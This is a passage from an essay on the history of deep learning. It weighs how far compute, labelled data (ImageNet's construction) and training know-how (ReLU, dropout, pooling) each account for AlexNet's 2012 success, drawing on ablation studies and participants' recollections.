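| Sigmoid with batch normalisation | 47.5% |
| Average pooling | 43.5% |
| No pooling, filters moved in larger steps | 47.2% |
| Half as many filters and neurons per layer | 41.6% |
| Twice as many | 53.3% |

In a smaller version of AlexNet, replacing ReLU with tanh raised the error by seven percentage points. If the full-size network's error had risen as much, few people would have called it a breakthrough. Its first-guess error on the 2010 images would have been 44.5% instead of 37.5%, barely below the 45.7% of the best hand-designed system.

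Seven points may overstate the loss from using tanh, though. The tanh network did hardly better than one with no activation function, in which only max pooling kept the layers from being a chain of weighted sums. That suggests the settings, which suited ReLU, were poor for tanh. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Object Recognition in Images* (2019) also found ReLU faster and apparently more accurate than tanh and sigmoid, but only over a short training run.

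More computing power might have made up for the lack of ReLUs. Doubling the width of the standard network gained 6.2 points but took roughly four times the arithmetic. If tanh networks benefit as much from width, a researcher without ReLUs could have recovered most of the loss with a computer four times as fast. By the CIFAR-10 test, the computer would need to be six times as fast. At the growth rate that Cireşan's group estimated, ReLUs were therefore worth roughly two to four years of hardware progress, far less than the gap between 1989 and 2012.

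Sigmoid networks failed completely without batch normalisation, but with it they slightly outperformed the standard ReLU network. Someone who had thought of batch normalisation first might never have needed ReLUs, so it is risky to call any one method indispensable.

Max pooling was also replaceable. The averaging used in LeNet was 3.6 points worse, but leaving out pooling and moving the filters further at each step worked as well as max pooling. Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported that overlapping pooling areas did better, but Mishkin and colleagues found that non-overlapping areas did about a point better than AlexNet's overlapping ones. They attribute this to the size of the output, since overlapping areas did better once they padded the edges.

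Their tests of batch size matter for the Pentium III cluster, which could have trained AlexNet in a reasonable time only with very large batches. Going from 256 to 1,024 images per batch lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 41.9%. Making each correction four times as large to match raised it to 46.5%. This fix takes one line of code, but a group in 2000 that didn't know it could easily have concluded that large batches don't work.

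### Dropout and the fully connected layers

The best evidence on dropout comes from the July 2012 paper, which appeared less than three months before the contest result. Hinton and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the 2010 ImageNet images with a single GTX 580. The network's first-guess error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it.

According to an appendix, the network without dropout also lacked the two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons, because these caused serious overfitting. The 6.2-point difference is therefore the combined effect of dropout and the layers it made usable. In AlexNet, those two layers hold about 54 million of the 61 million weights.

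The winning entry of 2010 had an error of 47.2%, and the best result published since then was 45.7%. Without dropout, the July network would have lost to systems with hand-designed features. With dropout, its error was 42.4%, and AlexNet later lowered that by 4.9 points. If a version without dropout had improved as much, its error would have been about 43.7%, two points better than the best hand-designed system, whereas AlexNet was eight points better. Dropout therefore seems to have been needed for a win large enough to change the field.

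Dropout increased training time from about two days to about four, partly because a network with dropout needs more passes over the training data.

Later networks dealt with overfitting in the large fully connected layers by removing those layers. GoogLeNet and ResNet instead average each filter's output over the whole image and feed the averages directly into the final classification. Dropout, like ReLU, was therefore one of several methods that could have worked.

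### The 1989 digit network with modern methods

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, added modern training methods to an old network, rather than removing them from a modern one. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, which had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original training run took three days on a Sun workstation, while Karpathy's took 90 seconds on a laptop.

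The original images seem to have been lost, so Karpathy used shrunken MNIST digits. His network misclassified 4.09% of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 5.00% in the 1989 paper. Each of the first five rows in the next table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version | Training images | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Error measure suited to choosing among categories | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% |
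| AdamW, which adapts the corrections for each weight | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% |
| 1989 method with more data | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods with more data | 50,000 | Not given | 1.25% |

Modern methods cut the error by 61%, and seven times as much data cut it by 33%. The modern methods would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve, which was still practical. For this small task, the methods helped more than the extra data and could have come much sooner.

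The largest gain came from shifting the images, which takes no theory. The first three rows differ too little to rank confidently, because chance can easily change a count of about 80 mistakes by nine. Karpathy also knew from three decades of other people's work what to try, and he chose his changes by looking at the test results.

After these changes, he tried several other recent inventions without much success. He concluded that further gains would have needed a larger network, and therefore a faster computer than anyone had in 1989. Recognising photographs is also much harder than reading digits, and AlexNet has about 6,000 times as many weights as the digit-reading network.

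### Krizhevsky's head start

Some of the know-how behind AlexNet was in code and habits rather than in published methods. Krizhevsky's *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10* (August 2010) described a network with many of AlexNet's parts two years before the contest. The network used overlapping max pooling and ReLUs capped at 6. It trained in batches of 128, as AlexNet later did. Krizhevsky chose that size because Nvidia's cards multiplied matrices about 50% faster when the dimensions were multiples of 64.

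The network reached 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.5% for the best earlier result. It had only two layers below the classifier, and Krizhevsky pre-trained both on 1.6 million unlabelled images. On a GTX 280, pre-training took 45 hours and training with labels took another 36, though he notes that most of this time was spent gaining the last fractions of a percent of accuracy.

By July 2012, the Toronto group had dropped pre-training and was getting better results in far less time.

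| Toronto network for CIFAR-10 | Pre-training | Card | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Yes | GTX 280 | 81 hours | 21.1% |
| July 2012, without dropout | No | GTX 580 | About 90 minutes | 16.6% |
| July 2012, with dropout | No | GTX 580 | About 90 minutes | 15.6% |

Training time fell by a factor of about 54, while the newer card's peak speed was only 2.5 times as high. The remaining factor of about 20 came from better code, dropping pre-training, and not spending days on tiny improvements. Know-how had improved faster than hardware over these two years, at least in this laboratory. The group had also learned that networks could do well without pre-training. Cireşan had reached the same conclusion by a different route, since his networks without pre-training had passed Krizhevsky's 2010 result within six months.

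*What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2016) also cites results suggesting that pre-training adds little once a network has the right activation functions. The paper was written in November 2011 but not released until 2016.

Krizhevsky shared the convolution routines that the Bonn group used, and by July 2012 he had also made public cuda-convnet, his full program for convolutional networks. Someone else with a GTX 580 could therefore have used much of AlexNet's software before AlexNet became known.

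The code also held details that the AlexNet paper left out or got wrong. In a footnote about one of their CIFAR-10 networks, Krizhevsky and colleagues say that they have no room to describe it and refer readers to the program's files. The 2012 paper gives the first layer 253,440 output values, which the 2017 reprint corrects to 290,400. Both versions state that the input is 224 pixels wide. But a filter 11 pixels wide that moves four pixels at a time fits in 55 positions only if the input is 227 pixels wide:

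(227 − 11) / 4 + 1 = 55

Errors like these would set a reader back a few hours. The long search for a good design was a bigger advantage, and several 2012 results on the same test images give an idea of how much it helped. The July network had a first-guess error of 42.4%. The conference's records include what is probably an early abstract of the AlexNet paper, with an error of 39.7% and a network of 500,000 neurons. The final paper reports 37.5% and 650,000 neurons. The second graphics card explains 1.7 points of the total improvement, and most of the rest presumably came from trying out designs.

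The group could not always tell which parts of a design were necessary. In the July network, many filters took input from randomly chosen groups of earlier filters, and the second layer also received a shrunken copy of the original photograph. Hinton and colleagues wrote that they had found this very complicated design necessary for the best results. AlexNet had neither feature and was more accurate.

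The Computer History Museum published the original 2012 code for AlexNet only in 2025. Hsu had first asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020, and the museum then spent five years negotiating with Google, which owned the rights. Google's staff also had to help identify the right version among many. By then programmers had recreated AlexNet many times from the paper, so the missing code had not kept anyone from using the ideas after 2012.

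### How early someone could have found them

Tests that remove a method from a working network measure what the method contributes, but not how long people had to search for it. To estimate the search time, it helps to ask whether an earlier researcher could have run an experiment small enough to be practical but large enough to show the benefit.

Computers in 2004 were fast enough for someone to discover dropout. Hinton and colleagues first tried it on MNIST, where the best published result for a plain network, without pre-training or distorted images, was 160 mistakes. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and also hiding a random 20% of the pixels reduced it to about 110. The smallest network in these tests had two hidden layers of 800 neurons. Training it for 3,000 passes takes about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, or roughly eight days on a 2004 Pentium 4 at the speed assumed in the previous section.

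But they might not have thought much of it. By 2003, convolutional networks trained on distorted images were making only about 40 mistakes on the same digits, so cutting a plain network's mistakes from 160 to 110 would have looked like a minor trick. Dropout helps most when a network has far more weights than its labels can determine, and few people were training such networks on photographs in 2004.

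ReLU was harder to discover with a small computer. When Karpathy replaced tanh with ReLU in the 1989 network and changed nothing else, he saw no substantial gain, so a researcher who tried this in 1989 would have had no reason to continue. The benefit was clear in the four-layer network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which took about an hour and a half on a GPU in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in language models.

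The most general of these methods, training convolutional networks directly on labels, was known by 2008. In a talk that May, *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) said that such networks outperformed other methods wherever labelled examples were plentiful. On distorted MNIST digits, for example, their error was 0.40%, compared with 0.67% for support vector machines. A year later, in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun (2009) warned that they did badly when labels were scarce, as on Caltech-101. In 2008, however, no collection of photographs was large enough to try the method on a thousand categories.

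## Labelled images before and after ImageNet

Before 2009, researchers could choose between small collections of carefully labelled photographs and one enormous collection of tiny, unreliably labelled ones. ImageNet was the first collection both large and accurate enough for a network like AlexNet. The training images for the ImageNet contest became public in May 2010, more than two years before AlexNet won. A shortage of labelled photographs could therefore explain why nobody built AlexNet in 2006, but it doesn't explain why it took until 2012.

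### The collections of 2003 to 2008

The last column of the table divides AlexNet's 60 million weights by the number of images in each collection.

| Collection | Images | Categories | Image size in pixels | Labels | AlexNet weights per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (2003) | 9,000 | 101 | About 300 × 200 | Checked by one person | 6,700 |
| PASCAL VOC (begun 2005, size in 2010) | 19,737 | 20 | Full photographs | Careful, with a box around each object | 3,000 |
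| NORB (2004) | About 24,000 | 5 | 96 × 96, grey | Certain, because researchers photographed known toys | 2,500 |
| LabelMe (2005) | 30,000 | About 200 | Full photographs | Volunteers chose objects and names freely | 2,000 |
| Tiny Images (2008) | 80 million | Tens of thousands | 32 × 32 | Unchecked, mostly wrong | 0.75 |
| ImageNet contest set (2010) | 1.2 million | 1,000 | About 400 × 350 on average | Checked by several paid workers | 50 |

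Uetz and Behnke reported that LabelMe had over 175,000 photographs, but Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, the paper that introduced that dataset, counted only 30,000 labelled ones. LabelMe's labels were also unevenly spread. Only 85 of its categories had more than 500 images each, compared with 6,570 in ImageNet, according to Li's 2010 slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*.

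Tiny Images was more than big enough. Its makers entered the words in WordNet, a database of English words, into image search engines and kept whatever images came back. Deng and colleagues estimate that 10 to 25% of the images in each category were correct. That would be 8 to 20 million images, several times as many as AlexNet used, but nobody knew which images were labelled correctly.

Deng and colleagues tested how much wrong labels mattered by trying to recognise animals from the labels of the 100 most similar pictures in a collection, counting each label as a vote. With pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, this worked better when the labels had been checked. A method that used the full-sized photographs did substantially better again. The experiment doesn't show how well a large convolutional network would have worked with so many wrong labels.

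In an introduction to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM, the vision researcher Jitendra Malik writes that his field regarded MNIST and CIFAR as toys and that Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC had too little training data. Good results on MNIST or CIFAR therefore didn't impress vision researchers, and the datasets they respected were too small to train a large neural network.

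### More weights than labels

A label chosen from 101 categories carries at most 6.7 bits, so all the labels in Caltech-101 supply about 60,000 bits. If AlexNet had been trained on Caltech-101, it would have had 1,000 weights for each bit. On the ImageNet contest images it had five weights per bit, and overfitting was already a serious problem. The Bonn group's network had overfitted badly on Caltech-101.

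The ratio of weights to training images is only a rough guide. Cireşan's largest plain digit network had 200 weights per training image and still matched the record, because it was trained on distorted copies of the digits. This technique works less well for photographs.

Experiments that change the number of images give more direct evidence. When Andrej Karpathy trained LeCun's 1989 digit network on seven times as much data, its error fell by a third. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 16.6% for a single network first trained on the 15-million-image release of ImageNet, compared with 18.2% for one trained only on the contest images. Using twelve times as many photographs reduced the error by at most 1.6 percentage points, and part of that reduction may have come from the first network's extra convolutional layer. Most of the additional photographs also belonged to categories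 outside the contest.

Mishkin and colleagues, who tested AlexNet's components one by one, also trained on random subsets of the contest images. They found that accuracy fell as the subsets shrank, and concluded that the quality of labels matters more than the quantity. That counts against Tiny Images as a substitute for ImageNet.

*Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a set of slides looking back on ImageNet, quotes Sun and colleagues, who describe performance on vision tasks as growing "linearly with orders of magnitude of training data size". This means that each tenfold increase in data improves performance by about the same amount. If the same rule applied at AlexNet's scale, using 400,000 images instead of 1.2 million would have reduced accuracy about half as much as using 120,000. A collection much smaller than ImageNet might then have been enough to beat the hand-designed systems,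 though by a smaller margin. However, Sun and colleagues worked with far larger collections, and the rule may fail when a network has so few examples that it memorises them.

The size of a collection also affected which method looked best. Li and her colleagues compared a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training image, with a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that separates a category from the others by the widest margin. Their ranking reversed as the number of categories grew towards 10,000. Researchers who tested only on small collections could therefore choose the wrong method for a large one.

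### How Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li made Caltech-101 as a doctoral student. She found candidate images with Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. She noticed that her programs did better with more varied data. In January 2007 she became an assistant professor at Princeton and set out to cover nearly every kind of object people encounter. One psychologist had estimated that there were about 30,000 kinds.

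Li took her list of nouns from WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller had begun at Princeton in 1985. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who had worked on WordNet for twenty years, had the office next to Li's. WordNet groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. It also separates the different meanings of a word, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money. Li planned to find 500 to 1,000 good photographs for each of tens of thousands of nouns.

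The group first collected candidate images from several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the program varied the queries. For "whippet" it also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and it translated the words into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, most of them wrong. Li reports that, on average, 26% of the results for mammals were correct, ranging from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

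People then had to check the candidates. Li's group estimated that a person could judge two images per second and that about three people should look at each one:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 checks ÷ 2 per second = 600 million seconds

That amounts to 19 years of nonstop work. The group tried having Princeton undergraduates choose the pictures, then considered having a program help. Li and Deng explain that they gave up on the program because a collection chosen by one can only be as good as the best programs of its time.

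In the summer of 2008, Li's group discovered Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where customers pay people small sums for short tasks. The group had no images in July 2008, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 people in 167 countries worked on the project.

Each worker saw a page of candidate pictures with a definition of the category and clicked on the ones that matched. Because some workers didn't read the definition, the group added a quiz on it. A program set how many people had to vote on each picture. At least ten people first voted on a sample from the category, and the program used their votes to calculate how reliable a smaller number of votes would be.

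| Votes on a picture | Probability that it shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Two yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Three yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Two yes, one no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

If the required probability was 0.95, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but even three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. This saved money on easy categories without lowering the standard for hard ones.

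Deng and colleagues had independent people check a sample of categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images and found five errors, the same rate. Other researchers have since estimated that about 6% of the validation images are mislabelled, probably because a picture can contain the named object and still fit another category better. That error rate is still far lower than the one in Tiny Images.

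### What colleagues thought of it

Few of Li's colleagues thought the project worthwhile. A few months in, a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". The university article *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked* (Schwarz, 2025) quotes Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project later, as saying that prestige came from building models and that most people saw little intellectual interest in collecting a dataset. Kai Li, a senior computer scientist at Princeton and no relation, was one of the few who supported it.

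Fei-Fei Li has written that her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". When the group presented ImageNet at the main computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster slot but no talk.

These recollections come mostly from people who turned out to be right, and such people tend to remember the doubters. But the doubts were reasonable, because the methods of 2007 gained little from more data, as the first two ImageNet contests later confirmed. Researchers who expected to keep using those methods had no reason to want fifteen million photographs.

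### How early someone could have made such a collection

ImageNet needed a list of categories, photographs on the web, a way to search for them, and many people to check the results. The list is by far the oldest of these.

| Input | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's image search (opened 2001) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flickr, a photo-sharing site (opened 2004) | No | No | Yes |
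| Mechanical Turk (announced November 2005) | No | No | Yes |

Everything needed to build a large collection of labelled images was available by 2006, and Li's group took only about five months on Mechanical Turk to reach 3 million images. Someone who started in early 2006 could probably have built a collection the size of the contest set within a year.

Mechanical Turk may not have been necessary. Li's figure of 19 years was for checking 400 million candidates, but training AlexNet required only 1.2 million good photographs. If one candidate in ten was good, people would have had to check 12 million. Checking each one three times, at two checks per second, would have taken 5,000 hours. At a third of that speed, the job would have taken 15,000 hours, or about nine months for ten full-time students, and cost $150,000 at $10 an hour. A research grant could have paid for that in 2003.

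The main doubt about 2003 is whether the web held enough suitable photographs. Malik says large labelled collections became possible because people wanted to share their pictures on sites such as Flickr. Caltech-101 had only about 90 images per category, but one person had checked them all, so its small size doesn't show that Google Images had no more suitable ones. A collector could also have limited the search to the thousand most common objects. In 2000, the project would have been much harder because there was no large image search engine.

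People had also thought of using crowds to label images before Mechanical Turk. In the ESP game, two strangers saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that players could label most images on the web in a few months if the game became as popular as the big online games. Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* reports a similar claim by von Ahn that 5,000 simultaneous players could label every image in Google's index in two months. It also reports that Google had taken up the idea.

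The game's labels would have been a poor match for AlexNet's task. Players in a hurry type "bird" more readily than "sparrow", and "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution. Only 60,000 of the labelled images were public in 2009. Still, the game is evidence that labour was no longer the obstacle by the middle of the decade.

Price could have been an obstacle for anyone who used Mechanical Turk carelessly. Teaching slides from Georgia Tech cite a 2008 example of 100,000 annotations for $5,000, or five cents each. At that rate, 36 million checks would have cost $1.8 million. Li's group avoided this cost by asking an easier yes-or-no question about a whole page of pictures at once.

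So the inputs for a contest-sized collection existed two or three years before ImageNet, and perhaps five. Before Li, nobody with the means to build one wanted it enough. She did not know that a thousand categories would be enough. She aimed for tens of thousands, and chose the smaller set later because the full collection was too unwieldy for contestants to use.

### Two contests without a neural network winner

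ImageNet (2010) released the training images for the first contest on 3 May 2010. AlexNet met the 2012 contest's deadline of 30 September, almost 29 months later.

| Year | Teams | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | Hand-designed descriptions of edges and texture, SVM | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Compressed Fisher vectors, SVM | 25.8% | 31.0% |
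| 2012 | 6 | Toronto | AlexNet | 15.3% | 26.2% |

The 2010 and 2011 winners both began with SIFT or similar descriptors, which record the direction and strength of the edges in a small patch of the image. A Fisher vector summarises how the patches in one photograph differ from those in a typical one. These vectors are very long, and the Xerox team compressed them so that it was practical to train on more than a million.

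The 2010 entry closest to a convolutional network was probably MIT's Hminmax, which had an error of 54.4%. Its name suggests that it was a version of HMAX, a model of the brain's visual system that alternates filters with max pooling but does not learn by back-propagation. In 2011 the Amsterdam team trained part of its system on a GPU, so the Toronto group was not the first to use one in the contest.

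By then Li was losing confidence. Understanding AI quotes her memoir on the first two contests: "If ImageNet was a bet, it was time to start wondering if we'd lost."

The error rates in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and swapped in 90 dog breeds in 2012. The 2010 images allow a cleaner comparison, because the organisers later published that year's test labels, so anyone could test a new system on them.

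| System tested on the 2010 images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 contest | 28.2% |
| Best result published before AlexNet | 25.7% |
| One AlexNet | 17.0% |

All three systems used the same labelled photographs for the same task. In about two years, researchers using hand-designed features improved results by 2.5 points, and AlexNet then improved them by another 8.7. Since no data was added, both gains came from different methods and the computing to run them.

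A suitable graphics card was also on sale when the images appeared. With code as good as Krizhevsky's, a GTX 280 from 2008 could have finished a training run in about a month. But in August 2010 Krizhevsky was still pre-training networks with two layers below the classifier, and his group had not yet developed dropout. The last two years before AlexNet therefore went mostly into learning how to design and train deeper networks, with some help from faster cards.

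The contest may have encouraged people to stay with familiar methods. To attract as many teams as possible, *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)* (Li, 2010) offered a ready-made recognition program and precomputed descriptors for all the images. ImageNet supplied SIFT features for 1.2 million of them. Teams could therefore take part without processing the images themselves, which helped those who wanted to build a better classifier on top of SIFT but not those who wanted to replace it.

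Even familiar methods were slow on the computers of the time. Li reports that training a simple SVM for 10,000 categories took a year of CPU time and training a better one took six years, so a single experiment took weeks on a cluster.

### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argues that data may have held back AI more than algorithms did. For six well-known AI successes, he counts how many years earlier the main algorithm was published and the main dataset became available.

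| Success | Main algorithm | Years since algorithm | Main dataset | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Read newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from the web | 0 |
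| Watson wins Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet contest images | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | More than 50 Atari games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

When a success needs several ingredients, it comes soon after the last one arrives. The averages are therefore what we would expect if data had been the last ingredient, but we would also expect them under other explanations.

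All six cases are successes. A fair test would also count the many large datasets that did not lead to a breakthrough within a few years. MNIST appeared in 1998, long before deep networks had notable success on it, and Tiny Images never led to a breakthrough like AlexNet. Labelled speech data existed in the 1990s, well over a decade before researchers applied deep learning to it.

Wissner-Gross also dates algorithms and data inconsistently, counting algorithms from a distant ancestor and data from the final version. For example, he dates Watson's documents from an update one year before the contest, though Wikipedia was ten years old. The choice makes a large difference for AlexNet, whose algorithm was 23 years old if counted from LeCun's convolutional network but under three months old if counted from the paper on dropout.

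GoogLeNet fits his case poorly. The contest's 1.28 million training images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, but the winning error fell from 16.4% to 11.7% and then to 6.8%, according to figures from Russakovsky and colleagues and from Li and Deng. Getting from AlexNet to near-human performance therefore took two years of work on networks and no new labels.

Some of the datasets may also have appeared because the methods were ready for them. Google gathered its text in the same year as its translation success, so collecting it was part of the project and a gap of zero years is expected. The Atari collection is a set of games for testing learning programs, and people build such sets when they have programs to test. In such cases a short gap is weak evidence about what caused the delay.

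ImageNet is a better example for Wissner-Gross because Li's group was hardly thinking about neural networks when it began, so it was not responding to progress in them. By 2008, LeCun was already reporting that convolutional networks did best where labels were plentiful, and his method still lacked enough labelled photographs.

But AlexNet also needed the right hardware, and the essay has no column for hardware. The GTX 580 graphics card went on sale in November 2010, six months after the contest images became available. AlexNet won a little over two years after the images became available and a little under two years after the card went on sale, so the timing alone gives no reason to favour either data or hardware as the explanation.

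## Participants' accounts and the arguments about compute, data and know-how

Dates alone can't show whether a lack of data or hardware delayed AlexNet. Several people involved have explained what they think was missing, and others have used the same history to make general arguments.

### Hinton's list of what went wrong

By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on back-propagation. The popular explanation was that it couldn't make good use of several hidden layers, whereas support vector machines required less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 course, Hinton rejected this explanation and gave three other reasons. Course slides from the University of Waterloo reproduce another version of his list, with larger numbers and a fourth item.

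| | 2012 lecture | Waterloo slides |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Hundreds of times too small | Thousands of times too small |
| Computers | Thousands of times too slow | Millions of times too slow |
| Starting weights | Typically too small, so gradients died out | Set "in a stupid way" |
| Activation function | Not mentioned | Wrong type |

Both figures for how much faster computers became can be right if they start from different years. LeCun's 1989 digit network needed about 64,000 multiplications to process an image, so its whole training run took roughly 6 × 10^10 operations. The run lasted three days, so the computer averaged about 250,000 operations per second. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards averaged about 10^12, four million times as many. They were only about 1,200 times as fast as one Pentium III processor in the cluster from 2000.

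Hinton's figure of "thousands" is harder to defend for data. The ImageNet contest had 165 times as many training images as LeCun used in 1989, and 20 times as many as MNIST. Only the full ImageNet release of 15 million images was thousands of times larger than LeCun's set, and using it improved AlexNet's results by at most 1.6 percentage points. Hinton may have had later and larger systems in mind.

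The last two rows of the table are know-how, and choosing better starting weights did not require a faster chip. Hinton treats them as secondary. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in the 2026 podcast series *Machine Learning*, that researchers in the 1980s thought back-propagation would solve everything, and that they just needed more data and compute but had not realised this was the main problem. That mistake was also a gap in know-how, because people who don't know that their experiments are too small will look for the fault in their methods.

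Hinton's career shows how hard it was to tell a good method from a bad one. He, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked out back-propagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. He tried it again in 1985, and it worked quite well. Soon afterwards he withdrew as an author of a set of books on neural networks just before publication, a decision he now calls a mistake. He withdrew because the books were mainly about back-propagation and he had decided that Boltzmann machines were the future.

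### Who decided to try ImageNet

Jitendra Malik, one of the sceptics in computer vision, recalls telling Hinton that researchers in the field would believe only results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. Malik likes to think that this conversation helped to inspire AlexNet. Hinton credits Sutskever with choosing ImageNet. He told Mitchell that he had not really wanted to work on it, but that Sutskever saw that back-propagation would do extremely well there and wanted Krizhevsky to take it on. The two accounts are compatible, because Malik's advice was about what evidence would persuade the field and didn't commit anyone to doing the work.

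Sutskever described his reasoning in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. He said that people did not know at first that they could train deep networks. James Martens, another of Hinton's students, then showed that it was possible, using a different optimisation method from the one AlexNet later used. Sutskever thought that the only remaining steps were to make the network big and find the data. ImageNet looked "unbelievably difficult", but he was sure that a large convolutional network would succeed on it with enough compute.

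In this account, evidence that deep networks could learn came first and prompted the search for data. Hsu dates the decision to 2011, when Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky. Hinton told Hsu that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky "made it work", and he himself got the Nobel Prize.

According to Hinton, LeCun realised when ImageNet appeared that convolutional networks could win the contest, and asked the students and postdocs in his New York laboratory to try, but they all declined. Hinton gives no reason, and this is a second-hand story about a friend, but it fits what LeCun was saying in public in 2008 about convolutional networks and plentiful labelled data. If it is accurate, a group outside Toronto also had the method and the data in 2010 or 2011 and lacked only someone willing to spend a year on the project.

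Fei-Fei Li gives equal weight to each ingredient. Understanding AI quotes her as saying that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time" in AlexNet, namely neural networks, big data and GPU computing. This describes the result fairly, but it groups everything from LeCun's 1989 network to dropout under "neural networks". On that grouping, neural networks count as the first element to be ready, although they were still changing in July 2012.

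### What hindsight does to these accounts

People who describe a success already know which of their expectations came true. Eleven years after AlexNet succeeded, Sutskever said that it had been bound to succeed. In 2012 he and his co-authors were less sure of their approach, because they still expected unsupervised pre-training to help. Remembered figures can also differ from published ones. Hinton told Mitchell that dropout helped by "about one percent", but his July 2012 paper reported a gain of 6.2 points from dropout together with the large layers that it made usable.

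Questions of credit also complicate these accounts. Schmidhuber objects that the standard history leaves out his group's earlier wins. NVIDIA's *AI Opener*, a company blog post about the conversation between Sutskever and Huang, emphasises the role of the company's chips. By contrast, Krizhevsky and colleagues write in the epilogue to the 2017 reprint that Li's group supplied "the essential missing ingredient". The prologue states that deep networks had needed both far more labelled data and "hugely more computation", so the epilogue reads more like a tribute than a considered judgement that data mattered more than hardware.

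The late Patrick Winston of MIT, who was not known for work on neural networks, had less at stake. He said in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that there were no impressive results "until computers grew up", and called this change the most important enabler of deep learning.

Statements from before 2012 are safer evidence, since nobody could fit them to the outcome. Hinton ended his lecture with a written bet from 1995. Larry Jackel, who ran a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks trained with back-propagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, bet that there wouldn't be, and also that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton said both were wrong, because the obstacle was practical rather than theoretical. The two leading experts were arguing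 about the future of neural networks, but neither bet on the size of computers or datasets.

Hinton's advice about GPUs is also on record from the time. A former student told him in about 2006 that GPUs suited neural networks. In a talk about speech at the 2009 NIPS machine learning conference, he told around a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards because their programs would run about thirty times as fast. Most of the people who might have built AlexNet therefore had a chance to hear about the hardware three years before AlexNet appeared.

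### Gwern's argument from cheap failures

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for a 2019 newsletter, asks why nearly everyone had been wrong to ignore neural networks. The core of the answer runs as follows:

1. With the right methods, researchers could have produced impressive demonstrations on supercomputers years before gaming cards were fast enough.
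2. They could find the right methods only by running many prototypes that failed.
3. Nobody would pay for so many failures on a supercomputer, because neural networks had no record of success.

The breakthrough therefore had to wait until a trial cost almost nothing.

The compute estimates support the first premise, with reservations. ASCI Red might have trained AlexNet in a few weeks or months in 1997, but no suitable collection of photographs existed then. The second premise fits the year Krizhevsky spent adjusting and retraining his network, but it fits some of the underlying discoveries less well. Cireşan's demonstration that deep networks can learn from random weights would have taken a few days on an ordinary processor, and showing the benefit of dropout would have taken about a week on a 2004 computer. So some of the useful trial and error already required little computing before 2009,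 but people had not tried it.

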